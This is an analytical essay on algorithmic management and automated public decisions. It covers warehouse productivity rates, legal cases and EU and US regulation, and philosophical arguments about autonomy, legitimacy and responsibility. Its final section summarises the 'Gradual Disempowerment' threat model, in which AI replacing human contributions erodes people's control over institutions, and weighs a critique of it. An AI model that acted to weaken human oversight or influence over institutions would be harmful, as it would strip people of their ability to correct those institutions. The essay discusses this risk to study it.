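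People who restock stations, clear away empty containers or train new staff generate no scans while doing so, so they look idle to the system unless someone enters a code for what they are doing. In *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, a conceptual paper without new data, Konjen (2025) argues that metrics also miss mentoring and informal leadership, and that employees therefore need a way to challenge the data about them and explain its context.

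Managers may also edit records for their own benefit. One worker said that managers hide hours in the system to improve their throughput per hour. If a team handles 9,000 items in 450 hours, its throughput is 20 an hour. A manager who moves 50 of those hours to another category raises it to 22.5, although the team has done no more work. Cheon and Erickson interviewed no managers, so this is only the workers' view. But it suggests that anyone who later checks a warning against the records will see figures that managers have already changed, for good reasons or bad.

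Workers also influence the figures. A worker shelving ten copies of the same book can scan the book and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten away together, and the system registers very fast work. A picker with a widely scattered route can log out for five minutes until the software gives the route to someone else, who may then get a warning for it. Friends scan an item at each other's stations so that a trip to the bathroom does not show up as time off task. As Goodhart's law would predict, the rate then partly measures who knows the tricks.

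Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to a game that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers competed to beat their quotas. The game made dull work more bearable and raised output. Most of the warehouse tricks likewise help workers meet the company's targets, so they are a limited form of resistance. The sample is small, and people who join online groups to ask for advice about their rate may be more worried about it than their colleagues. Cheon and Erickson also had no access to the warehouses or the software, and Amazon may have changed its procedures since the fieldwork, which began in 2020.

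### How common such tools are

Surveys give very different figures for the use of algorithmic management, largely because they count different things. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

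A firm counts as a user if it has any of 15 kinds of tool, including one that schedules work or records working hours. The tool need not use artificial intelligence or process the data it collects. The OECD acknowledges that this breadth explains the high figures. In the four European countries, only 35 per cent of firms had a tool for evaluating workers. Across all six countries, 14 per cent had one for sanctioning poor performance, the use closest to Amazon's warnings.

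A Eurobarometer survey, one of the European Union's regular polls, found a lower figure in October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used AI or algorithmic management. The survey left out the largest companies and counted the two technologies together, so a firm whose only AI is a customer chatbot counts as a user. It also found that 36 per cent monitored performance and productivity with these tools. EUbusiness reports this as a share of all the companies interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports it as a share of the users. If The Brussels Times is right, the share of all companies is only about 15 per cent.

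Ninety per cent of the companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated. Employers reported these figures themselves, and a supervisor who approves every warning the software proposes would presumably count as a person taking a decision.

*Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by the EU agency Eurofound, counts employees instead of firms. It uses a 2024 survey that asked employees whether computer programs monitored their performance, allocated their tasks or scheduled their work. Counting employees is probably a better guide to how many people such tools affect, since a firm may own a tool and use it on only a few staff. But employees may not know what software their managers use. Some of the Amazon workers learned how the company tracked them only from colleagues or online groups.

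Sixty per cent of the managers in the OECD survey thought the tools had improved their decisions, mainly because they had more information and could decide faster. But nearly two thirds of those who used the tools had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, at 28 per cent, and 27 per cent said they could not follow the software's logic. A manager who can't follow the logic will find it hard to explain a warning to the person who receives it.

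### The Houston teachers

In the early 2010s the school district in Houston, Texas, began to rate teachers partly with EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS, and used low scores as grounds for ending their contracts. EVAAS produces a value-added score, an estimate of how much a teacher has contributed to pupils' test results. In a very simple version, an analyst predicts each pupil's result from earlier tests and compares it with the actual one. If a class was predicted to average 62 points and averaged 58, the teacher's score is −4. The real model was much more complicated and analysed the records of the whole district together. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores.

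The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* that part of their case could go to trial. The United States Constitution forbids government bodies from taking someone's property without due process of law, and a public employee's right to a job under a contract can count as property. Earlier cases had established that a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error.

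Smith concluded that Houston's teachers could not do this. A mistake in the data or code could make a score wrong, and teachers could not recalculate it without the secret parts of the method. The district did not check the scores either. It had told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change everyone else's score. A teacher who found an error therefore could not expect a prompt correction.

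Smith thought the district could not dismiss people on the basis of secret calculations, even though SAS was entitled to its trade secrets. If the policy and the trade secrets conflicted, the district would have to give up the policy. The district settled before trial later in 2017, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not verify.

The teachers had also argued that using the scores at all was irrational, but Smith rejected this because the Constitution lets governments use quite blunt tools. He did not find that EVAAS was a bad measure of teaching. A district could meet his standard with a crude formula, provided it published the formula and let teachers check the calculations. The constitutional guarantee also binds only government bodies, so it does not protect an Amazon picker.

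### Rights against a decision

European data protection law applies to private employers too. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, in principle, a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A dismissal clearly has serious effects, but it is less certain that a single warning does.

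An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a manager sign every dismissal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have less legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not be responsible for the refusal.

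A company that sells employers scores of job applicants or staff is in much the same position as SCHUFA. The ruling applies less clearly to a warehouse, where the employer both calculates the rate and makes the decision. But an employer whose managers nearly always follow the rate may struggle to persuade a court that people make the decisions. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that people may demand an explanation of how a system actually used their data, a right the Houston teachers did not have. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

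The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is more specific, but it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery and taxi apps. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) gives the invented example of a courier whose app restricts her account for breaking "platform rules", without naming the rules or anyone she could ask. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons and, if the courier requests a review, normally reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Some acted close to the deadline, including Greece, which sent its bill to parliament only in November, as Enikos.gr's *Βουλή* reports.

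Legal 500's *California Enacts SB 947* (2026) summarises a new California law for ordinary employees. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employee must receive a written notice saying so. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the result, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The reviewer can draw on evidence such as witness interviews or the employee's work, but may instead use only the data behind the result. SmarterArticles objects that a reviewer who does this is checking the machine's work with the machine's own numbers. The Allegheny screeners caught errors because they could look at other records, but the California law does not require reviewers to look at any.

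### Rules for the earlier steps

A right to contest a dismissal applies after software has collected the data and compared the worker with a target. Some laws apply earlier. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to process certain data, including data on workers' emotional state and private conversations. It also requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems they use and what kinds of decisions those systems make. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls these the EU's first algorithmic transparency duties. A California law signed on the same day as SB 947 bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems.

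The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself. It classes AI for hiring, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring as high-risk, along with AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour. Employers will have to appoint competent people to oversee these systems, and tell workers and their representatives before using them. Workers will be able to ask what part the system played in an important decision about them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for employment systems.

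The Act may also exclude some of the most important calculations. It defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, which leaves out programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. Dividing a picker's items by her hours and comparing the result with 200 involves no inference. The employer could dismiss her on that basis without using AI in the legal sense, though the GDPR would still apply.

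California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply whether or not the technology counts as AI. The state's privacy agency completed them in 2025, and from January 2027 they will require larger businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions about them, including decisions on hiring, pay and dismissal. People will also be able to ask how the technology reached a result and, in some cases, opt out. But the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, so an employer has no such duties if a manager understands the result, considers other information and has the authority to change it.

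Hardly any of these laws deal with the target itself. A bill in New Jersey would partly do so. Jackson Lewis' *New Regulation On Employer Use Of AI-Based Systems In Workplace?* (2026) reports that the employer would have to describe any productivity quota in a notice at least 60 days before introducing the tool, and could not punish anyone for missing a quota it had not disclosed. A state senate committee approved the bill unanimously in October 2026 and sent it to another committee. The bill would end the guesswork that some Amazon workers described, but an employer could still set a quota of 420 items an hour if it disclosed it.

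### Reviewing a decision and bargaining over the measure

Suppose two pickers must average 200 items an hour, and each collects 1,900 in a ten-hour shift. Both have a rate of 190, and both get a warning. The conveyor stopped for 40 minutes while the first was working. If she asks for a review, the manager can leave out the lost time and recalculate:

1,900 / 9⅓ ≈ 204

The manager then withdraws the warning. The second picker had no interruption, but 150 of her items were heavy boxes, which take longer to move. A review will confirm that she collected 1,900 items in ten hours and that the requirement was 2,000, so her warning will stand. It would help her if a heavy box counted as two items, because her rate would then be

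(1,750 + 2 × 150) / 10 = 205

Someone reviewing a single case normally cannot make that change. One worker Cheon and Erickson interviewed wanted Amazon to give credit for large and difficult items, but on her own she could do little more than ask. A union could negotiate that credit, which would also protect pickers who never complain.

Social Europe's opinion article *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* argues that unions should be able to negotiate over the purpose and design of automated management systems, and over major changes to them even while an existing agreement is in force. Unions traditionally negotiate over pay, working time, targets and discipline. If an employer buys software that already contains choices about these things, those choices can look like technical necessities, and the collective agreement may have little to do with how people actually work.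 Unions would also need access to independent experts, since it is hard to negotiate over a formula that only the supplier understands.

Consultation gives workers less power than bargaining because the employer can listen and then do as it likes. The New Jersey bill would require an employer to answer a union's concerns in writing before using a new tool, but the answer could be a refusal. In the OECD survey, managers at almost two thirds of firms that used algorithmic management said their firm consulted workers or their representatives. The survey does not show how often consultation changed anything.

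Bargaining also has problems. Pickers who mostly handle small items might oppose extra credit for heavy boxes if the company raised the target to offset it, and a union that follows its majority could leave the others worse off. Many workers have no union. Social Europe suggests joint committees for them, but a committee that can't call a strike has less leverage. Even a good agreement doesn't prevent errors in individual records, so the first picker still needs someone to look at her case if the conveyor stops.

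### Consultation in three German firms

There is a little evidence on what happens when workers help design such systems. Social Europe describes an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms, in which workers, managers and works councils (elected bodies that represent a firm's employees) discussed how to design new technology. They could produce designs that were "judged to preserve productivity gains while improving job quality". The article's summary goes further, stating that consultation actually did both. A judgement about a design is weaker evidence than a comparison of output and working conditions before and after a firm adopts it. The experiment makes it plausible that better jobs need not reduce productivity, but three firms in one industry are too few to show that this is usually true.

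German works councils also have more than a right to be consulted. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, an arbitration panel decides. Managers have a good reason to listen to a council that can block a system. An American employer who asks workers for comments faces no such pressure, so the result might be different even if the discussions followed the same format.

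The firms' managers might still have avoided correcting some records if they had asked workers about the job before setting the rate. Pickers know which shelves are hard to reach and which jobs leave no scans, and the people who design the software may not. An employer could accept this efficiency argument without giving workers any say over the pace.

### Objections to new rules

Employers complain about the cost of such laws. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, an earlier version of the state's new law, because it would have required employers to notify workers before using an automated system. He thought this was too burdensome for businesses that used harmless tools. The New Jersey bill would be more expensive. Before an employer used a monitoring tool, an independent auditor would have to confirm that the tool served a permitted purpose by the least invasive means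 and with as little data as possible. The employer would also have to give 60 days' notice of every significant change, which would be difficult for a firm that updates its software every month.

Legislators can reduce the cost by limiting the duties to serious decisions. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, leaves out app-based workers and does not require notice before a system is used. Newsom signed it, but the savings came partly from giving workers less protection. A picker who first hears about the system when she loses her job has had no chance to adjust her work or ask for a correction beforehand.

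In the Eurobarometer survey, half the companies named high investment costs as a barrier to wider use of AI and algorithmic management, and 49 per cent named legal uncertainty. The investment costs are mainly for the technology, so they do not show that regulation is too expensive. Employers could cite legal uncertainty as a reason not to add more rules, but EUbusiness presents the planned EU legislation as a way to clarify existing rules. Either view could be right, depending on how well the new law is written.

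Critics also object that the laws are too broad or too vague. A law that used the OECD's definition would apply to a café that plans its shifts with an app. Business groups complained that SB 947 does not say when an employer "primarily relies" on a system, so an employer that looks at both a productivity score and a supervisor's report may not know whether it has to send a notice. The law's exclusion of calculators and databases also creates uncertainty, because an employer might argue that a program that divides items by hours is only a calculator.

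A law limited to AI would be narrower, but it might not cover the warehouse rate. Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026), a Romanian article, points out that a system built on simple formulas can affect work as much as one that uses AI. Defining the law's scope by consequence would probably be better. A rule that applied whenever a score could lead to someone losing pay or a job would cover the picker's rate, whatever software produced it, but would exclude most uses of the café's app.

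The objection about duplication has some force. A European company may have to follow the GDPR, the AI Act and national labour law for the same tool. When Newsom vetoed SB 7, he pointed to the state's new privacy rules, which already covered some of the same issues. The federal government has a related concern about different rules in every state. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a non-binding White House framework from March 2026 that asks Congress to override unduly burdensome state AI laws. A draft federal bill that became public in June would stop states from regulating the *development* of AI models for three years, but it would probably leave in place laws about how employers use software.

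Social Europe replies that existing European laws overlap but do not cover everyone. The Platform Work Directive does not cover an employed warehouse picker. If her rate is calculated by simple division, the AI Act does not apply either. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a manager really considers each warning. Her employer can also handle her data lawfully and still set an unreasonable target. National labour law may protect her, but how well depends on the country.

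The European Commission has accepted at least part of this argument. Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* reports that the Commission considers the current rules fragmented and is preparing a Quality Jobs Act, which would include algorithmic management. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push* says 12 trade unions and 22 employers' organisations responded to a first consultation. A second, which ended on 28 September 2026, covered possible measures to make automated decisions more transparent and limit excessive monitoring. According to Money.ro, the Commission had not decided whether to include an explicit right to contest an algorithm's decision. At the end of November, Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu said she hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. The European Parliament and the member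 states would then have to agree on a text before workers could rely on it.

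## What is lost: autonomy, responsibility and legitimacy

Autonomy is the capacity to act on one's own judgement and aims, and rules and programs often take it from one person and give it to another. A union that negotiates a lower picking rate, for example, gives pickers more control over their day and their managers less. Some critics of automated decisions worry about the official's loss of autonomy, others about the worker's, the applicant's or the voter's.

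### Whose autonomy changes

When the housing council made its points score binding, the officer lost most of her freedom to act on her own judgement. Applicants gained some freedom, because they no longer depended on her good opinion and could find out what earned points. A man who knows that a doctor's certificate is worth 20 points can ask for one. But the family with the damp wall lost out, because nobody in the office could act on what they said. The public, in whose name the council makes the rule, gained if its elected councillors could decide what counts as need and rely on the office to follow their decision.

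Workers who are measured have different interests. In a warehouse, a system records how fast a picker works, and her supervisor decides what to do about it. This measurement takes away much of her control over her pace. But it also makes it harder for a supervisor who dislikes her to call her slow falsely, provided he cannot edit the record.

Suppose the council now replaces its score with a program whose weights the supplier keeps secret. The officer loses nothing more and notices little difference. But applicants can no longer use the published score to work out what counts, and councillors can no longer use it to check that the office follows their priorities.

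### Decisions that call for wisdom

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed back into questions. It shocked him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists expected such programs to treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give certain decisions to computers even if computers could make them. Roughly, he reasoned like this:

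1. Some decisions, such as a judge's, call for wisdom and for respect towards the person concerned.
2. People gain that kind of understanding by living a human life, which no computer does.
3. Nobody should give a decision to something that lacks the understanding it calls for.
4. So people should not give such decisions to computers, however good the computers' answers are.

Better programs do not answer Weizenbaum's main objection, which was not that a computer would get the answer wrong. It is less clear how much a shared human life improves a decision. The Dutch scholarship officials drew on their knowledge of life when they decided that girls needed less money because they could sew. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, notes that these tools have raised concerns about accountability and have also made the limits of human judgement more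 obvious. If wisdom should improve results, researchers can test for it, and in bail decisions they have found less of it than one would hope.

Weizenbaum could reply that, whatever the results, a state that sends someone to prison may owe that person a decision by somebody who knows what it means to lose years of one's life. Accuracy figures could not refute this claim, but it covers far fewer decisions. Hardly anyone needs compassion from the office that pays child benefit, as long as the money arrives. The claim also counts against fixed sentences imposed by human judges, because the judge's understanding then makes no difference. Weizenbaum might well have accepted this, since he subtitled the book *From Judgment to Calculation*.

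He also objected to uses of computers whose side effects people cannot fully foresee or reverse, unless the use meets a pressing need that nothing else can meet. This is easier to apply than a test of wisdom, because an agency can ask before buying a program how it would return to its previous process.

### Taking part and understanding

An agency can make good decisions in a way the public cannot follow. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He asks whether such a system is legitimate, meaning that it has the right to make coercive decisions about people's lives. In his view, legitimacy depends partly on how good the decisions are and partly on how the procedure treats people.

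Danaher adapts an argument by the political philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Even if experts would decide better, Estlund thinks, they need to justify their authority with reasons that other people can understand. Danaher applies the point to algorithms:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
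2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So increasing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon warehouses, where software puts goods wherever a shelf has space, so very different products lie side by side. Workers know this is efficient, but they cannot find an item without the software. Danaher thinks citizens need to know more about a system that has power over them than that it is efficient. A government should not just tell taxpayers that a program picks out likely evaders. Taxpayers need not read every line of code, but they must be able to examine and question the factors the program uses.

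Danaher gives three reasons why it is difficult for governments to use only programs that people can examine. Firms and agencies keep programs secret, programmers often cannot explain the results of a program that has learned from data, and each new program depends on many others. The Dutch benefit and tax systems had a similar problem even with rules that people had written.

But whether algorithms limit understanding depends on what people could understand before. When the housing officer decided alone, a refused family could ask for her reasons but could not check whether she applied them to anyone else. With a published score, the family can add up its points, find a mistake, compare itself with a neighbour and ask a councillor why damp does not count. The rule is easier to challenge than her private judgement, even if a computer applies it. The Houston teachers could do none of this,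 because the supplier kept the method secret. Danaher's argument is strong against systems like Houston's and much weaker against a program that applies a short public rule.

Danaher doubts that a right to human review would solve the problem. Few citizens or judges could understand a complicated program without experts, so the experts would gain the power instead. He admits that people already depend on experts to explain public decisions, but regards this as a compromise to escape if possible. Many tax codes would fail his demanding standard even with no computers involved, so it seems more useful for comparing two procedures than for accepting or rejecting one.

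Danaher does not recommend getting rid of the algorithms. They can predict better than people, help understaffed tax offices find evasion, and perhaps reduce the influence of officials' prejudices, although programmers can build in their own. *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, a reply to Danaher, argues that the threat has troubling implications for social justice, but that governments still seem to have good reasons to use such systems to support decisions.

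Danaher also considers a remedy in which every citizen gets an AI assistant that explains the government's programs. Chatbots have since made this much more practical, but his objections still apply, because governments and companies have far more data than individuals, someone else has to build the assistant, and people may simply do what it advises. A chatbot could help the family understand a published points score, but it could not reveal weights that the supplier keeps secret.

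Public opinion seems to favour keeping people involved. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, asked people to rate the fairness of procedures for policing, school admissions and refugee placement. They rated machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement as the fairest and fully automated decisions as the least fair. These ratings show what people accept, which may differ from what is legitimate. An agency could make a program more acceptable by adding a reviewer who rarely corrects anything, giving the public the false reassurance that Green warned about.

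### Adopting a metric as one's own aim

Indicators can also change what people want. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a couple on holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. Value capture, as he defines it, occurs when people or groups with rich or still-developing values find an explicit, usually simpler version of those values in their surroundings, such as a score, and let that version dominate their decisions in that part of life without adapting it.

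A person can use a score without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim for 10,000 steps a day and ask after a few months whether it is working. If her knees hurt, she drops the target. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy. Capture can be hard to notice because people may go on describing their values as before. An academic may still say that he cares about truth, but judge each of his articles by how often others cite it.

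Nguyen's argument against capture is about how well values fit:

1. People live better if they adjust their values to their own character and circumstances in the light of experience.
2. Large institutions need metrics that work in the same way everywhere, so individuals cannot adjust them.
3. Someone who adopts such a metric unchanged gives up that adjustment.
4. So value capture tends to leave people with values that suit them badly, even if they agreed to it.

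Nguyen (2021) made a stronger claim in the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, where he wrote that people who internalise such metrics damage their own autonomy. In the later article he says he is undecided, because people get many of their values from parents, friends and communities without becoming less autonomous. Someone who wants to exercise but never manages to may also buy a tracker, and its score then helps her act on her own aim. Nguyen thinks people tend to overlook what they lose through capture, though he does not think it is always wrong.

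Capture can be hard to distinguish from a response to rewards. Nguyen cites the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found that American law students began to choose schools mainly by a magazine's ranking. He accepts that some did so because employers look at the ranking too. The United Nations' Human Development Index may be better evidence of capture. Governments became eager to rise in its ranking even though no concrete reward depended on it and its makers warned that it greatly oversimplified the quality of life.

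Many Amazon pickers do not seem captured. A worker who tricks the system into registering fast work knows that the rate is different from good work. The managers of English ambulance trusts are harder to judge. A manager who moved depots into towns may have feared for his job, or may have come to believe that reaching patients in eight minutes was the same thing as good care. Removing the threat of dismissal would probably change what he does if he acted from fear, but not if he believed in the target. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, Nguyen himself nearly left philosophy after years of writing for journal rankings that nobody had told him to care about.

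Letting people choose the metric does not entirely solve the problem. In a slightly fictionalised example, Nguyen describes humanities staff at his university agreeing to propose two targets to its administrators, a 5 per cent increase in posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted more creative work, but that was not on the list because nobody could track it from year to year. Pickers who bargain over their rate would have the same difficulty. They could get extra credit for heavy boxes, but it would be hard to write a formula that gives credit for helping a new colleague.

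Nguyen proposes using common measures where the benefits of large-scale cooperation outweigh the drawbacks, as with vaccination, and leaving other values to smaller groups or individuals. An employer could apply this by measuring only what it needs for coordination, though it would lose some comparisons between teams.

### Treating someone as an individual

A standard rule may suit most applicants and still be wrong for one of them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that "individual justice" requires human judgement. His argument has four steps:

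1. Individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases.
2. A program gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so it generalises.
3. A person can consider facts and reasons that nobody anticipated.
4. So only human judgement can provide individual justice.

Adding more detail to the program does not change this. In an earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns imagines a college that allows for the obstacles some applicants face by treating a score of 1,500 from a disadvantaged group as equal to 1,600 from anyone else. This may be fairer, but it assumes that everyone in the group faced obstacles worth 100 points. Any more precise category would still group together people who differ in other ways. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects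 that predictive algorithms in court rely on knowledge about populations, while law has traditionally gained its credibility by looking carefully at the particular person.

People generalise too. The Dutch official who saw a student arrive by car and refused him a grant had met the student and still judged him by a rule of thumb. An official can find out that the car is borrowed, but only if he asks. His discretion also gave him arbitrary power over the student. If Binns is right, individual justice requires a human decision-maker, who may well fail to provide it.

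Binns also discusses how individual justice can conflict with consistency. If the officer gives the family a flat because of the damp, another household with the same points and a damp wall may fairly ask why she did not visit them. Individual attention can also be unequal. Suppose 40 refused households have good reasons that the form does not record. Twenty are used to dealing with officials, and 15 of these appeal. Only five of the other 20 do. If the officer grants every appeal, she decides each one correctly, but the process favours the households used to dealing with officials, because three quarters of them get individual justice, compared with a quarter of the rest.

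The council could reduce this inequality by having the officer visit a random sample of refused households as well as those that appeal. These extra visits would cost more, and some households would not welcome them. Human attention can be a burden, as it is for taxpayers whom the Dutch fraud-risk rules select for examination.

### When nobody seems responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for the worry that nobody may be answerable for what a learning machine does. The argument also applies to simpler programs:

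1. It is fair to hold someone to account for a decision only if that person could have decided otherwise and could have known what was at stake.
2. When a program decides a case, the programmer may know nothing about the case, the official may be unable to change the result, and the manager may have approved only the system as a whole.
3. The program cannot answer for the decision itself.
4. So there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold to account.

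This describes the people closest to a single case better than it describes those who set up the system. Under Robodebt, no Australian official looked at a claimant's record and decided that she owed money, but officials and ministers had chosen the averaging rule and could have chosen otherwise. The American officials who used ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants were also easy to identify.

Responsibility is often spread among many people, each of whom can blame someone else. The SCHUFA ruling reduced this problem by holding that a credit agency's score could itself count as a decision. Legislatures can also reduce it in advance by stating who must explain a result, correct it and pay for any damage it causes.

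There may still be a real gap in responsibility if a careful agency tests a program thoroughly and the program then makes a mistake nobody could have foreseen. The agency can compensate the victim without blaming anyone, as some countries do for rare injuries from vaccines. Compensation covers the loss, but the victim may also want someone to explain the decision and admit it was wrong.

An agency looking for someone to hold responsible may pick the wrong person, as Detroit's police chief arguably did after the wrongful arrest. Mowshowitz's worry about staff who keep only a technical duty applies here, because giving a reviewer full moral responsibility without matching authority would be unfair. She should answer for errors she could have noticed and corrected. If she has learned from failed attempts that objecting is useless, her superiors share the blame for what she lets through.

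People identified as responsible may still face no consequences. In the Robodebt case, investigators named two corrupt officials but referred neither to prosecutors. This can happen in a large organisation whether or not it uses software.

### Delegation and the power to take it back

Delegation does not always reduce autonomy. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate is pursuing her own aim of getting well, and a council that lets a program add up points may free its officer to visit people at home. This reply to the critics also has a simple structure:

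1. Acting on one's own aims includes choosing which decisions to make oneself.
2. Someone who can take a decision back, and sometimes checks whether she should, still controls whether the delegation continues.
3. So a delegation that its maker can revoke may be an exercise of autonomy.

The argument applies only to whoever delegates. The council can switch off the program, but the officer and the family with the damp wall cannot. Their autonomy depends instead on things such as a right to appeal or a say in the rule. The public can revoke the delegation only indirectly, by voting or protesting, and only if it knows the delegation exists.

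The council needs more than a clause that lets it end the contract. It must be able to learn from a source other than the program that something is wrong, and it needs staff who can do the work and another way of making decisions that it can use without a long interruption.

In 2020, the pandemic forced the government to cancel A-levels, the main school-leaving exams in England. Exam boards, working within limits set by the regulator, instead used an algorithm to generate grades from data such as a school's past results and its teachers' rankings of their students. *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023), a speech by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes it as perhaps the best-known algorithm in British public services. Many students received lower grades than their teachers had estimated. After protests, the government abandoned the calculated grades within days and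 let students use their teachers' estimates.

The government could replace the algorithm quickly because schools had already submitted a grade for every student, and the teachers knew the students' work. If the exam boards had collected only past results, the government would have had nothing to replace it with. But the change raised average grades sharply and left some universities with more students than they had planned for.

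The housing council might find it harder. Suppose three officers used to assess 900 applications a year, or 300 each. The program makes applying easier, applications rise to 3,000 a year, and the council keeps one officer. It would need ten to return to human decisions at the same pace. The council keeps all its legal powers but becomes less able to use them every year that applications rise and officers leave.

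The council could keep some of this ability by having the remaining officer decide a random 5 per cent of applications before she sees the score. That is 150 cases, or half a year's work. She would stay in practice, and the council would learn where her judgement and the score differ. The fall in detection among Polish colonoscopy doctors, if it reflects a loss of skill, suggests that even experienced people need such practice. If the council thinks half a salary is too much to pay, it should not count on being able to go back.

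Revocation can also be too easy. A fisheries commission that drops its formula whenever the result is unwelcome gains little from having committed to a rule. An organisation can deal with this by requiring a reason and a named decision-maker for any departure, while keeping the staff and records needed to make one.

### From single decisions to whole institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend these worries to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any sudden takeover by AI:

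1. Institutions serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI could replace much of what people contribute.
3. Institutions that depend less on people would have less reason to serve them, and people would have less power to correct them.
4. Problems in one institution can make others worse, for example when firms use their wealth to influence laws.
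5. So people could gradually, and perhaps permanently, lose influence over the institutions they live under.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on AI with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. They also value officials' discretion, however well or badly officials judge individual cases, because governments need people to carry out their orders, and police officers, soldiers and clerks can refuse. The discretion that let a housing officer favour her friends would also let her resist an unjust instruction. If AI systems replaced enough officials, a government would have fewer people to persuade, and anyone who tried to review its decisions might need more AI to understand them.

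In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. The scenario leaves out conflict and organised resistance, which have often changed how societies use new technology. People respond to what they think a technology will do as well as to its actual effects, so they may act before they have lost much influence. The protests against England's exam algorithm and the legal challenge to Robodebt are small examples.

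Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They reply that a government trying to protect human jobs would face opposition from companies with growing wealth and political influence, and that AI might make it harder for people to organise. Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed, and he offers his historical examples as guides to what might happen rather than as predictions. But he gives good reason to doubt that current trends would simply continue. His objection is strongest for the years when institutions still need people. Robodebt's victims could turn to lawyers, judges and journalists, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when such people have much less influence.
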